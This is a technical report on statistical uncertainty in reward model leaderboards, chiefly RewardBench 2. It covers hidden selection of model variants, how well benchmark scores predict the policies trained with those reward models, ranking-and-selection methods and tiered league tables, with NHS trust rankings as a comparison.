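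It must also use the correlation between the scores that determine the ranking. In one family of five language models, the correlation between models was 0.90 across all items but only 0.46 for the average of their two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark contributed 91% of the variance in that average, and the models agreed much less on its items. For the same reason, agreement between models from the same family on Precise IF and Ties would matter most on RewardBench 2. The correlation also depends on the choice of random unit. It rose from 0.46 to 0.92 when Yang and Chen used the larger benchmark's 57 subjects as the random units instead of its individual items.

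Yang and Chen then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 language models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested each model's lead over the next one down. Of the 394 leads, 391 were not statistically significant in an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, before any allowance for hidden variants. The median z-score was 0.17.

The top-ranked model's lead, with a z of 2.61, was one of the three significant leads. It would remain significant with 13 hidden variants if the siblings' correlation were at least 0.42, with 17 if it were at least 0.56, and with 27, the number Meta tested on Arena, if it were at least 0.69. Allowing for error in the other inputs raises that last threshold to 0.85. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead with a z of 3.01 remained significant with 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56 under every adjustment. None of this shows that any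 developer on the leaderboard ran hidden tests.

On a crowded leaderboard, sampling error already puts most leads in doubt, so hidden selection can overturn only the few that remain. One of these is the top model's 2.0-point lead on RewardBench 2. If the top two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that lead has a z of 1.9, just above the 1.64 that a one-sided test requires. The table shows how many variants the top model's developer could have tested, counting the one submitted, with the lead still significant (own calculations).

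| Correlation between sibling variants | Most variants the lead survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, z falls to 1.3 and the lead fails the test even with a single variant.

### Selection in published reward model results

Some selection among reward models is disclosed. For each language model judge, Malik and colleagues reported the better result from two prompts. If the two prompts are equally good and their results have a correlation of 0.8, choosing the better result raises a judge's score by about 0.3 points on average (own calculation). That is as large as many of the gaps in the middle of the table.

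In the main comparison of their own reward models, Malik and colleagues likewise show only the best run for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. They chose it from runs that differed in learning rate, number of passes through the data and random seed. The model ranked 20th in the running example, which scored 72.8, is the best run for its combination. Another run with the same base model and data scored 71.9, lower than the last model in the table.

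How much the top score overstates future performance depends on whether the reader plans to use the checkpoint or repeat the recipe. Suppose a developer trains six reward models with the same recipe, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the correlation between their sampling errors is 0.8. The best run will then score about 0.9 points above the average run. About half of that lead is luck with the items, so someone who downloads the checkpoint should expect it to score about 0.4 points lower on new items. The other half is a real advantage of that checkpoint, but a new run wouldn't inherit it, so someone who repeats the recipe once should expect a score about 0.9 points lower (own calculations). These figures are rough because the standard deviation of 0.7 is based on only two pairs of runs.

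Many released reward models also share a base model. Eleven of the 21 models in the running example have one of three base models in their names (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B or Gemma 2 27B). Models with the same base tend to get the same items right by luck, so a large group of them adds less to the expected top score than the same number of unrelated models would. But items that happen to suit one base model can raise the scores of the whole group, and comparing its members with each other will not reveal this.

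It is uncertain how strongly sibling reward models are correlated. Yang and Chen measured correlations between language models, and the results varied with the training method. The typical correlation was 0.42 to 0.58 among variants trained on example answers. It was 0.81 among variants trained on preferences, because preference training had changed the models very little.

### Tuning to the first RewardBench

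When a developer uses benchmark scores to decide what to train next, each new variant can fit the benchmark's peculiarities more closely. Yang and Chen's calculation does not cover this case because it assumes the set of variants was fixed in advance.

The first RewardBench was vulnerable to such tuning. It was the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and it took its prompts and many of its answers from existing public tests, so they could have ended up in training data.

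Malik and colleagues suspected such tuning because the old and new scores agreed less well for outside models than for their own, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. For 17 of their own models, the scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97, but three of the 17 were very bad models that they had trained on reversed preferences. These three raise the correlation because they fail on both versions. Without them, it is 0.90 (own calculation).

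The effect of training data also suggests that the top score is too high. Malik and colleagues describe Skywork's preference data as selected from existing datasets to achieve high scores on existing benchmarks. They trained reward models on this data and on a more general collection called Tulu, using the same five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average score of the best runs in each domain of RewardBench 2 (own calculations).

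| Domain | Origin | Tulu data | Skywork data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Reworked from older benchmarks | 73.7 | 89.0 | +15.3 |
| Safety | Reworked from older benchmarks | 81.9 | 88.7 | +6.8 |
| Math | Reworked from older benchmarks | 63.2 | 63.0 | −0.2 |
| Factuality | New | 72.8 | 61.9 | −10.9 |
| Precise IF | New | 36.1 | 37.1 | +1.0 |
| Ties | New | 57.6 | 59.9 | +2.3 |

Skywork's data helped most in two domains that had counterparts in the first RewardBench and did the most harm in a domain that had none. Tuning to the old benchmark would produce this pattern, but so would a dataset with many good examples of on-topic and safe answers and few of factually accurate ones. The lack of any gain in Math is slight evidence against tuning.

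In Land and Bikel's audit of wrong labels, the top model in the running example agreed with those labels about twice as often as other reward models did. This is harder to explain innocently, because a model that gets better at judging answers should disagree with wrong labels more often. It suggests that the model learned something specific to these benchmarks or to the datasets behind them, whether or not anyone intended it.

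RewardBench 2 is better protected against contamination than the first version. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues found no overlap with 20 widely used tests of language models. Their check did not cover the datasets developers use to train reward models. The prompts also became public when the benchmark was released, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality for a model trained after the release than for an older one.

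## Comparing benchmarks by how well they predict trained models

Even a benchmark with clean labels and no leaked items may measure the wrong thing. Developers want a reward model that improves a language model's answers, so researchers judge benchmarks by whether higher-scoring reward models lead to better answers. They use each of several reward models for best-of-N selection or training, then correlate the quality of the resulting answers with the benchmark scores. A correlation of 1 means that quality rises in a straight line with the scores, 0 means that there is no linear trend, and −1 means that quality falls in a straight line.

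Each reward model adds one point to the correlation and may require a full training run. Most of these studies are therefore small, and some new benchmarks are published without the test. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared 24 reward models on preferences for different writing styles but left training runs to future work.

### What the studies found

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), now mostly of historical interest, was an early benchmark with such a test. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine popular reward models to score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with one from a randomly drawn rank. They trained one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely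 relative to the lower-scoring one.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three unmodified ones. PPE's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the resulting Arena scores, and the best predictor was accuracy at guessing which answer a user had preferred. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the same results. Four of the nine trained copies scored slightly below the Llama model they started from.

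Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in two ways. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the answer it rated best out of 16, for prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average quality of a model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. All the answers came from one fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They also tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were then correct for the choice to matter much.

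The second test used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy, meaning the language model being trained, averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table groups the results by how the reward model was made.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
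| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Derived from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 selection, yet barely improved the policy. Their lineage was still fairly close, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in later training. The nine reward models in the first row had benchmark scores spanning 18.7 points, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another.

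*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The policy Qwen3-8B kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but got worse when trained with RRM-32B. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

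Lai and colleagues therefore proposed a fidelity score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reasons given for it also match reference reasons compiled by Gemini 3 Pro. Across their trained policies, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.95 with average results, compared with 0.37 for ordinary label accuracy. The gap was also large on RewardBench 2 (0.92 against 0.38) and PPE's human preference data (0.96 against 0.22).

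Ma and colleagues tested Personalized RewardBench with six reward models and a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model graded how well the policy's answers met each user's stated needs. The rank correlation between the reward models' order on the benchmark and their order by these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks reached at most 0.14.

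### The sample is the number of reward models

More items make each benchmark score more precise, but they do not add points to the correlation. The sample size is the number of reward models, n. The statistician R. A. Fisher's method for finding a confidence interval first converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ]

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3). The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and r = (exp(2z) − 1) / (exp(2z) + 1) converts its endpoints back to correlations.

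Suppose a study of six reward models finds a correlation of 0.9. Then z is 1.47 and the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58, so the interval for z runs from 0.34 to 2.60. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99, so the benchmark could be a rather weak predictor or a nearly perfect one.

For the nine reward models in the first row of the table above, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is −0.26. The value of z is also −0.26 and its standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41, so the interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49 (own calculations). That interval is too wide to show that better reward models train worse policies, or that the benchmark is useless within this group. The next table applies the same method to the main results (intervals are own calculations).

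| Study | Use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, same lineage | PPO | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Lai and colleagues, label accuracy | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity score | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
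| Ma and colleagues (rank correlation) | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | about −0.6 to 0.9 |

The intervals assume that the reward models are unrelated and that the measure was chosen in advance. But Frick and colleagues compared several dozen combinations of metric and prompt category. If 50 measures were unrelated to the results and to each other, the best of them would still reach a correlation of about 0.7 on average across nine reward models (own calculation). PPE's measures overlap heavily, so the true inflation is smaller, but 0.77 is probably still too high because, like a leaderboard's top score, it was selected as the highest of many.

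The narrow accuracy intervals that Ma and colleagues rely on, based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, show only that the benchmark scores are precise, not that they predict anything. The six scores range from 54% to 71% with standard errors of about 0.9 points, so even an unlimited number of pairs would raise the expected correlation by only about 1%. If the benchmark ranked the six models at random, a rank correlation of at least 0.37 would occur about one time in four (own calculations).

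The result also depends on the type of correlation. When calculated from scores instead of ranks, the correlation is −0.27 for best-of-16 and −0.34 for PPO (own calculations), mainly because the smallest InternLM2 model came last on the benchmark but second in both uses.

The training results were also erratic. One policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, although the model had scored about 0.14 on both before this training. Ma and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have let some runs collapse.

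### Testing whether one benchmark predicts better than another

A benchmark's creators usually want to show that it predicts better than other benchmarks. Comparing their Fisher intervals is the wrong test, because both correlations come from the same reward models and training results. One training run that goes badly by chance can affect both.

The standard remedy is a test that E. J. Williams published in 1959. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two benchmarks' correlations with the results, r₁₂ for their correlation with each other, and m for the average of r₁ and r₂. Then

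t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [ 2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³ ] )

where D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The analyst compares t with the t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

In the R-Align study, the gap between correlations of 0.95 and 0.37 on HelpSteer3 is large but not statistically significant at the 5% level. Lai and colleagues list training results for six reward models. Their published correlations can be reproduced by adding a seventh, RRM-32B, and assuming that the policy trained with it averaged about 54.8. With these seven models, the fidelity score and label accuracy have a correlation of 0.26 with each other on HelpSteer3, and testing the difference between 0.95 and 0.37 gives a t of 2.5, below the 2.78 required for significance. On the other two benchmarks t is 3.2, which is significant (own calculations).

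All three comparisons use the same seven trained policies, so they are not independent confirmations. They also depend heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates with the results at 0.81 and the fidelity score correlates at 0.90, and none of the three gaps is close to significant (own calculations).

Two of the remaining six reward models were trained to give reasons that match the references, so they were bound to do well on the fidelity score. The policies trained with them were also the best, but better training in general could explain both. The study makes a good case that unsound reasons can accompany a failed training run, but it does not establish how much better the fidelity score predicts results.

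### Bad models, narrow ranges and shared ancestors

The choice of reward models can change a correlation as much as the choice of benchmark does. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the trained result is 0.72. Removing only the worst reward model lowers it to 0.21, and removing all three deliberately bad ones lowers it to −0.72 (own calculations). A Fisher interval would not reveal this sensitivity to a few reward models, because it assumes the points follow a two-dimensional bell curve with no extreme outliers.

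A narrow range of scores has the opposite effect. If results follow the same straight line throughout, with equal scatter around it, a correlation r in the full group shrinks within a narrower group to

r × u / √( 1 − r² + r²u² )

where u is the standard deviation of scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. With r = 0.87 and a group with a quarter of the spread, the correlation is only 0.40 (own calculation with an invented u). A developer choosing among the top few reward models should therefore expect much less guidance than 0.87 suggests. Range restriction may also have contributed to the negative correlation between the first RewardBench and PPE's results, because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench.

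Chance differences in training also matter more when the range is narrow. Two pairs of Malik and colleagues' reward models have identical listed settings within each pair, yet the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3 in one pair, and 54.5 and 55.8 in the other. These gaps of 0.8 and 1.3 points are about as large as the 1.2-point range among the nine same-lineage reward models. Most of the variation within that group could therefore be noise, which no benchmark can predict.

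Reward models built on the same or related base models tend to have similar benchmark scores and similar results in use, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found that more than half of the top 30 entries on the first RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model as their base. If the 113 models in the best-of-16 test provided only as much evidence as 30 unrelated ones, the interval around 0.87 would widen to 0.74–0.94 (own calculation), which would still support the conclusion that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 results well.

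PPE's evidence is more fragile. The nine reward models' accuracies on difficult prompts, as listed in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, have a correlation of 0.71 with the trained models' Arena scores. The two Athene reward models, from the same developer, lead on both measures, and without them the correlation is 0.28 (own calculations). Frick and some co-authors also worked on Athene, though the voters did not know which model they were judging.

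A benchmark can also correlate highly with the performance of trained models and still be poor at identifying the best ones. *A Systematic Analysis* trained reward models from 40 base models and compared their RewardBench scores with the base models' scores on 33 ordinary language benchmarks. Many of the correlations were 0.8 or higher, but the five base models that scored highest on a benchmark often had little overlap with the five that made the best reward models.

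### How closely the benchmarks agree

Malik and colleagues also scored their 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the first RewardBench and the two parts of PPE, which test agreement with human preferences and with verifiably correct answers. The correlations between the five evaluations ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. The three deliberately bad models inflate these figures, so the table shows agreement with RewardBench 2 both with and without them. The last column was calculated for this report.

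| Compared with RewardBench 2 | All 17 reward models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| First RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |

All five evaluations can detect a broken reward model. Their rankings of working models agree less, especially when one benchmark measures correctness and another measures human preference.

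Strong agreement between two benchmarks limits how much they can differ in how well they predict results. If their correlation with each other is 0.97 and one has a correlation of 0.87 with the results, the other's correlation with the results must be between 0.72 and 0.96. Differences within that range can still matter, and strong agreement makes them easier to detect, just as correlated errors make it easier to compare two reward models on the same items. For example, if the true correlations with results were 0.87 and 0.82, a study would need about 50 unrelated reward models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference when the benchmarks' correlation with each other is 0.97, but about 330 when it is 0.5 (own calculations).

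Seventeen reward models are too few for either case. Showing that a new benchmark predicts slightly better than an established one therefore requires far more training runs than any of the studies above included.

### Whether accuracy is the right target

The weak results for training have led some researchers to argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward models' accuracy and the performance of the policies trained with them. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. One likely reason is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and learns to favour whatever the reward model overrates.

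Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make a mathematical argument about reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ among the policy's own answers to a prompt. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and training adjusts the log-odds of the good answer. The slope of the expected reward, which determines how fast the policy improves, is

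slope = p(1 − p) × (r_good − r_bad)

and the reward variance is p(1 − p) × (r_good − r_bad)². When the two scores are almost equal, both quantities are close to zero and the policy hardly learns, even if the reward model always ranks the good answer first.

For example, let p be 0.5. One reward model always ranks the two answers correctly but scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so its slope is 0.005. Another scores them 0.9 and 0.1 but gets the order wrong on one prompt in ten, so its average slope is 0.16. The less accurate reward model improves the policy 32 times as fast at first (own calculation with invented scores). The accurate one could still produce the better policy with enough training, but real training runs have limited time.

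Reward variance depends on the policy's answers, so a reward model can suit one policy but not another. This might explain why the reward models derived from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed to improve Tulu 3, but Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N selection well. This method uses only the order of the scores, so reward variance doesn't affect it. Accuracy also identified the reward models that did the most damage in PPO training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for training, and they advise developers to apply a top model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the checkpoint.

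Reward variance alone would also be a poor replacement for accuracy. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the variance 100 times as large, so variance comparisons require a common scale. A reward model that gave random scores could also have high variance without helping the policy improve. Accuracy affects whether the policy moves towards better answers, while variance affects how fast. A leaderboard can publish the same accuracy figure for all users, but each developer would have to measure variance on the policy they plan to train.

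Larger experiments could show how much each measure adds. If a measure's true correlation with training results were 0.5, a study would need about 29 unrelated reward models to detect it 80% of the time (own calculation). None of the PPO and DPO studies described here used that many.

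## Choosing a reward model and publishing a leaderboard when the order is unresolved

Developers have to choose a reward model, and operators have to publish a leaderboard, before anyone runs those larger experiments. A developer needs one good model and an operator needs to show readers which differences the data support, so neither needs to know the full order. Engineers have the developer's problem when they use noisy simulations to find the best of several designs, and statisticians have studied it since the 1950s as "ranking and selection".

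### Keeping every model that could be the best

Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, explain the two classic methods. Gupta's subset selection, from 1956, takes the data as given and drops only the candidates that are clearly behind. For reward models the rule is

keep a model if its score ≥ top score − h × SE of its gap to the top

The truly best model is dropped only if some weaker model beats it by more than h standard errors. h keeps that chance to 5% if it is the value that the largest of k − 1 standard normal variables exceeds 5% of the time, where k is the number of models. The variables have a correlation of 0.5 with each other because each represents a gap to the same best model. For two models h is 1.64, for five it is 2.16 and for 21 it is about 2.65 (own calculation).

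In the running example, the rule keeps the top three models if the models' errors are unrelated and the top two if their correlation is 0.5. In the first case, PGRM, in fourth place, only just drops out, while the rank intervals calculated earlier showed that five models could be first. Gupta's set is smaller because it is designed only to avoid excluding the best model, while a rank interval must also limit how low a model might rank.

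Bechhofer's indifference-zone method, from 1954, always picks a single model and asks how much data that takes. The user names the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and collects

n = 2h²σ² / δ²

results per candidate, where σ² is the variance of one result. The candidate with the highest average wins. If the best candidate is at least δ ahead of the rest, the method picks it with 95% probability.

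That promise rarely applies on a crowded leaderboard, because the best model is seldom δ ahead of the second-best. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, prefer a guarantee that the chosen candidate is within δ of the best, whatever the true gaps are. Kim and Nelson show that Bechhofer's method also provides this guarantee, at least when the variances are known and equal.

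A leaderboard reader can't choose n, but can turn the formula round and ask what δ the existing items support. For RewardBench 2 it is about 4.0 points with unrelated errors and 2.8 at a correlation of 0.5. Once the scores are known, the limit on the cost of a particular pick can be tighter or looser than that. With 95% confidence for all the models at once, a pick is at most

h × SE of the gap − (its score − a rival's score)

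points worse than any given rival, or no worse if the result is negative. The table gives the largest of these costs over all rivals (own calculations).

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A model stays in if it trails the top score by less than | about 4.0 points | about 2.8 points |
| Models kept | Places 1 to 3 | Places 1 and 2 |
| Most that picking first place could cost | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
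| Most that picking second place could cost | 6.0 points | 4.9 points |

These limits cover sampling error only, and not the leader's tendency to agree with wrong labels.

The set also depends on which skill the developer needs. Malik and colleagues found that scores in the Math domain predicted best-of-16 results especially well in both mathematics and coding. Applying Gupta's rule to Math alone keeps two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, under either assumption about the errors. The overall leader is 12 points behind and is excluded (own calculation).

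### When the top score should decide

If two reward models cost the same and are equally convenient, the higher-scoring one is the better bet for a developer who has to choose now, even when its lead is far from significant. The expected loss from taking the rival instead is the expected true difference between the two models, which is the observed gap after shrinkage. This calculation doesn't use a significance test, and it gives an expected loss of about 1.8 points for the top two models and about 0.4 for two mid-table models half a point apart (own calculations).

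But even fairly weak considerations can outweigh a difference of 0.4 points, or even 1.8. Among the 14 reward models that Malik and colleagues tried to make well and used in both tests, benchmark scores ranged over 22.8 points and best-of-16 results over 8.4. One benchmark point thus corresponded to at most about 0.4 points of answer quality, and the leader's advantage over second place to perhaps 0.7 (own calculations, very rough). In PPO training, differences of this size had no visible effect.

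Running cost is an obvious tie-breaker. The leader has 8 billion parameters according to its name, and the next two have 72 and 70 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the leader's weights need about 16 gigabytes of memory and the others' need at least 140 (own calculation), so the highest-scoring model of the three is also the cheapest to run. A model's licence can also decide the choice, for example if it forbids commercial use.

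For reinforcement learning, a reward model from the policy's model family is usually a better choice than one with a slightly higher score, since a mismatch lowered results by several points in Malik and colleagues' experiments. A match is also more practical. Models from different families often split text into tokens differently, and Malik and colleagues left reward models with this difference out of their training runs because they are complicated to connect to the policy.

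Choosing the top-scoring reward model without further testing is least justified when a wrong choice would be hard to reverse, as before a long training run, or when there is a specific reason to doubt the score. In those cases, the developer should test the candidates that have not been ruled out on prompts from the intended use.

### How many items a second test needs

Suppose a developer has two candidates left. Let d be the share of items on which exactly one of them is right, and g the true gap in accuracy. The paired difference on one item has a variance of about d, so the standard error of the gap is √(d/n). For a significant result at the 5% level, the observed gap must be 1.96 standard errors. It will fall short half the time if the true gap is exactly that large. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of success to 80%, so

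n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

With a disagreement rate of 20% and a gap of 2 points, this gives 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.02², or about 3,900 items. The table covers other cases (own calculations).

| Share of items on which exactly one model is right | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 940 |

Two models that are each right 80% of the time would disagree on 32% of items if their errors were unrelated, and on 16% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot of 100 or 200 items.

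RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, less than half of the 3,900. If all items counted equally, a true 2-point gap between two models that disagree on 20% of items would be statistically significant only about 49% of the time. The benchmark weights its items unequally, which makes its average about as precise as one from 1,140 equally weighted items and lowers that chance to about a third (own calculations).

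Choosing the better model, however, takes far fewer items than proving that it is better. With the same 1,865 equally weighted items, the better model would score higher 97% of the time, even though the difference would be significant in only half of those tests. When two models are 2 points apart, Bechhofer's method needs about 1,350 items to pick the better one with 95% probability (own calculations). That is about a third of the 3,900 items a developer needs to convince other people, for example in a paper that claims an improvement.

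Labeling is usually the largest expense, and most items don't need a label. If each item has two answers, the developer can run both models on all the prompts first and ask people to judge only the pairs on which the models choose differently. Exactly one model is right on each of those pairs, and the pairs on which the models agree can't affect the gap. In the example, about 780 labels give the same result as 3,900 (own calculation). Careless labeling would reduce this saving, because wrong labels shrink the measured gap.

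A test can also stop early. Kim and Nelson describe a method published by Paulson in 1964, which takes results one at a time and drops a candidate as soon as it is clearly behind. For three reward models, a 20% disagreement rate and a δ of 2 points, the rule can be written as

drop a model if it trails the current leader by more than 37 − r/100 right answers after r items

I calculated these figures with the method's tuning constant λ set to half of δ. A model has to be 32 answers behind to be dropped after 500 items, but only 17 behind after 2,000. The test never needs more than about 3,700 items. A model that is truly 5 points worse than the best is typically dropped after about 600 items, and one that is 2 points worse after about 1,200. Bechhofer's method would use about 1,850 in every case. If the best model leads by at least 2 points, the chance of wrongly dropping it is at most 5%,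 however often the developer looks at the results. Running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result doesn't provide this guarantee.

### Rank intervals or tiers

A leaderboard operator must first decide what to publish beside the score. Xu and colleagues think every leaderboard should publish rank intervals and tiers with the raw ranking. Tiers are easier to read, but their boundaries are arbitrary. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier grows from 13 systems to 29 as the share of resamples that each rank interval covers rises from 80% to 99%. No statistical argument favours one share over another, yet the choice can determine whether the system in 14th place makes the leading tier.

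Tiers also divide models into separate groups even when the data don't support clean divisions. In the running example, at a correlation of 0.5, the data can't separate the first model from the second or the second from the third, but they do separate the first from the third. Any set of tiers must therefore either split two models that the data can't separate or group two that they can. Rank intervals avoid this problem because each model gets its own range, but a column of entries such as "3–21" looks like a refusal to rank the models.

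England's National Health Service (NHS) attaches consequences to tiers. Since September 2025 the government has published quarterly league tables of NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets an average score across many measures, from 1 (best) to 4, and a place in one of four segments. Trusts in the top segment may get more freedom, and those that persistently do badly get intervention. The segments start out as quarters of the list, so a quarter of trusts always begin in the bottom one, even if all of them improve.

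Between the first two quarters, 38 trusts changed segment. NHS England found that 24 of these moves did not reflect a significant change in score. Another six came from a rule that keeps trusts in financial deficit out of the top two segments, so only eight reflected a significant change. Nine other trusts had significant changes in score but stayed in the same segment. The score of Oxleas, a mental health and community trust, got worse by 0.54 points, but the trust moved up a segment because the deficit rule no longer applied to it.

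NHS England advised readers not to judge a trust's progress by its segment alone. Instead, it used funnel plots of the change in score, with wider limits for trusts that report fewer measures. Even a significant change could reflect a change in the data reported. For example, Birmingham Community Healthcare improved partly because a measure it had reported incompletely began to count. A leaderboard operator who wants tiers could take the same precaution by moving a model to a new tier only when a paired test supports the move.

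### A minimum lead for first place

An operator could also require a newcomer to beat the current leader by some margin before taking first place. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the amount selection adds to the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, the median rise in the top score in 2025 was 0.8 points, less than the estimated inflation of 0.9.

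This rule favours the model that entered first. A new model that is truly half a point better would usually stay in second place, and under Gupta's rule a new model in the RewardBench 2 table would need a lead of about 2.8 points at a correlation of 0.5. Small real gains can still add up if the operator compares each new model with the last confirmed leader rather than the latest entry. Two successive gains of 0.8 points would then pass a threshold of 0.9. Giving joint first place to every model that could be best is simpler, and fairer to new models.

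More items would help with all of these choices, especially in the domains where the error is largest. On RewardBench 2, doubling the number of items in only Math, Precise IF and Ties would add 445 items, making the benchmark 24% larger, and would cut the standard error of the leader's score from 1.08 points to 0.80 (own calculation).

### Item results, hidden variants and weights

Releasing each model's result on every item lets anyone calculate paired errors. SWE-bench releases these results in a public repository, and Xu and colleagues needed them for their analysis of it. The objection is that item results also help developers tune their models to the test, because they show which items a rival gets right. An operator worried about this can instead publish, for each pair of models in each domain, how many items only the first got right and how many only the second did. The 21 models in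 the running example form 210 pairs, so the five domains that use plain accuracy would require 2,100 counts (own calculation), none of which identifies an item. For Ties, the operator would publish a standard error instead.

Asking developers how many variants they tested takes little effort, and readers need the number to judge a narrow lead. But nobody can check the answer when the benchmark is public and developers can run it themselves. An honest developer who reports 30 variants may also look worse than one who reports none. The question works better on a leaderboard where every test goes through the operator, who can count the tests.

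Domain weights need a stated reason because they can determine the order. The NHS tables have the same weakness. The King's Fund, a health think tank, objected that a trust's rank on emergency waiting times has no consistent relationship with its rank on waits for planned treatment or cancer diagnosis, so the public learns little from a single overall rank. Patient Safety Learning also reports that the number of measures used for acute hospital trusts rose from 23 to 35 under the updated framework, so a trust's rank could move without any change in its care.

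The consultancy CEPA built a dashboard for *Rating the rankings* (2026) that shows how trusts' ranks change when all trusts are judged on the same measures, or only on measures that patients notice. A reward model leaderboard could similarly let readers set their own weights. Developers would then quote whichever weights rank their own models first, so the operator should still set one default in advance and explain it.

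### What boards and public authorities show now

In November 2026, Arena showed more of its uncertainty than most leaderboards, listing a margin, a vote count and a rank spread for each model. TabArena, the leaderboard for prediction models, publishes intervals for its scores but not for its ranks, as Neuhof and Benjamini point out. The RewardBench 2 table has no intervals for scores or ranks.

NHS England calculates 95% intervals for each trust's score and rank, which is more than most AI leaderboards do. For one trust near the top of the list, the interval ran from 1.4 to 2.6 for the average score and from 3rd to 90th for the rank. These intervals reflect how much a trust's results vary from one measure to another, so they resemble the calculation that treated the six domains of RewardBench 2 as a sample, not the one based on items. NHS England also offers the dashboard data as files for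 others to analyze.

However, the intervals are in a separate statistics tab. The main table of acute trusts has columns for score, segment and rank, but not for uncertainty. In one edition, NHS England ranked Queen Victoria Hospital second with a score of 1.58 and Northumbria Healthcare third with 1.59. The government's announcement, *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards* (2025), warned in its background notes that differences between neighbouring trusts were "unlikely to be significant". It also said that ranks were only a rough guide to where a trust sits. Giving trusts separate ranks for a difference of 0.01 seems inconsistent with both warnings.

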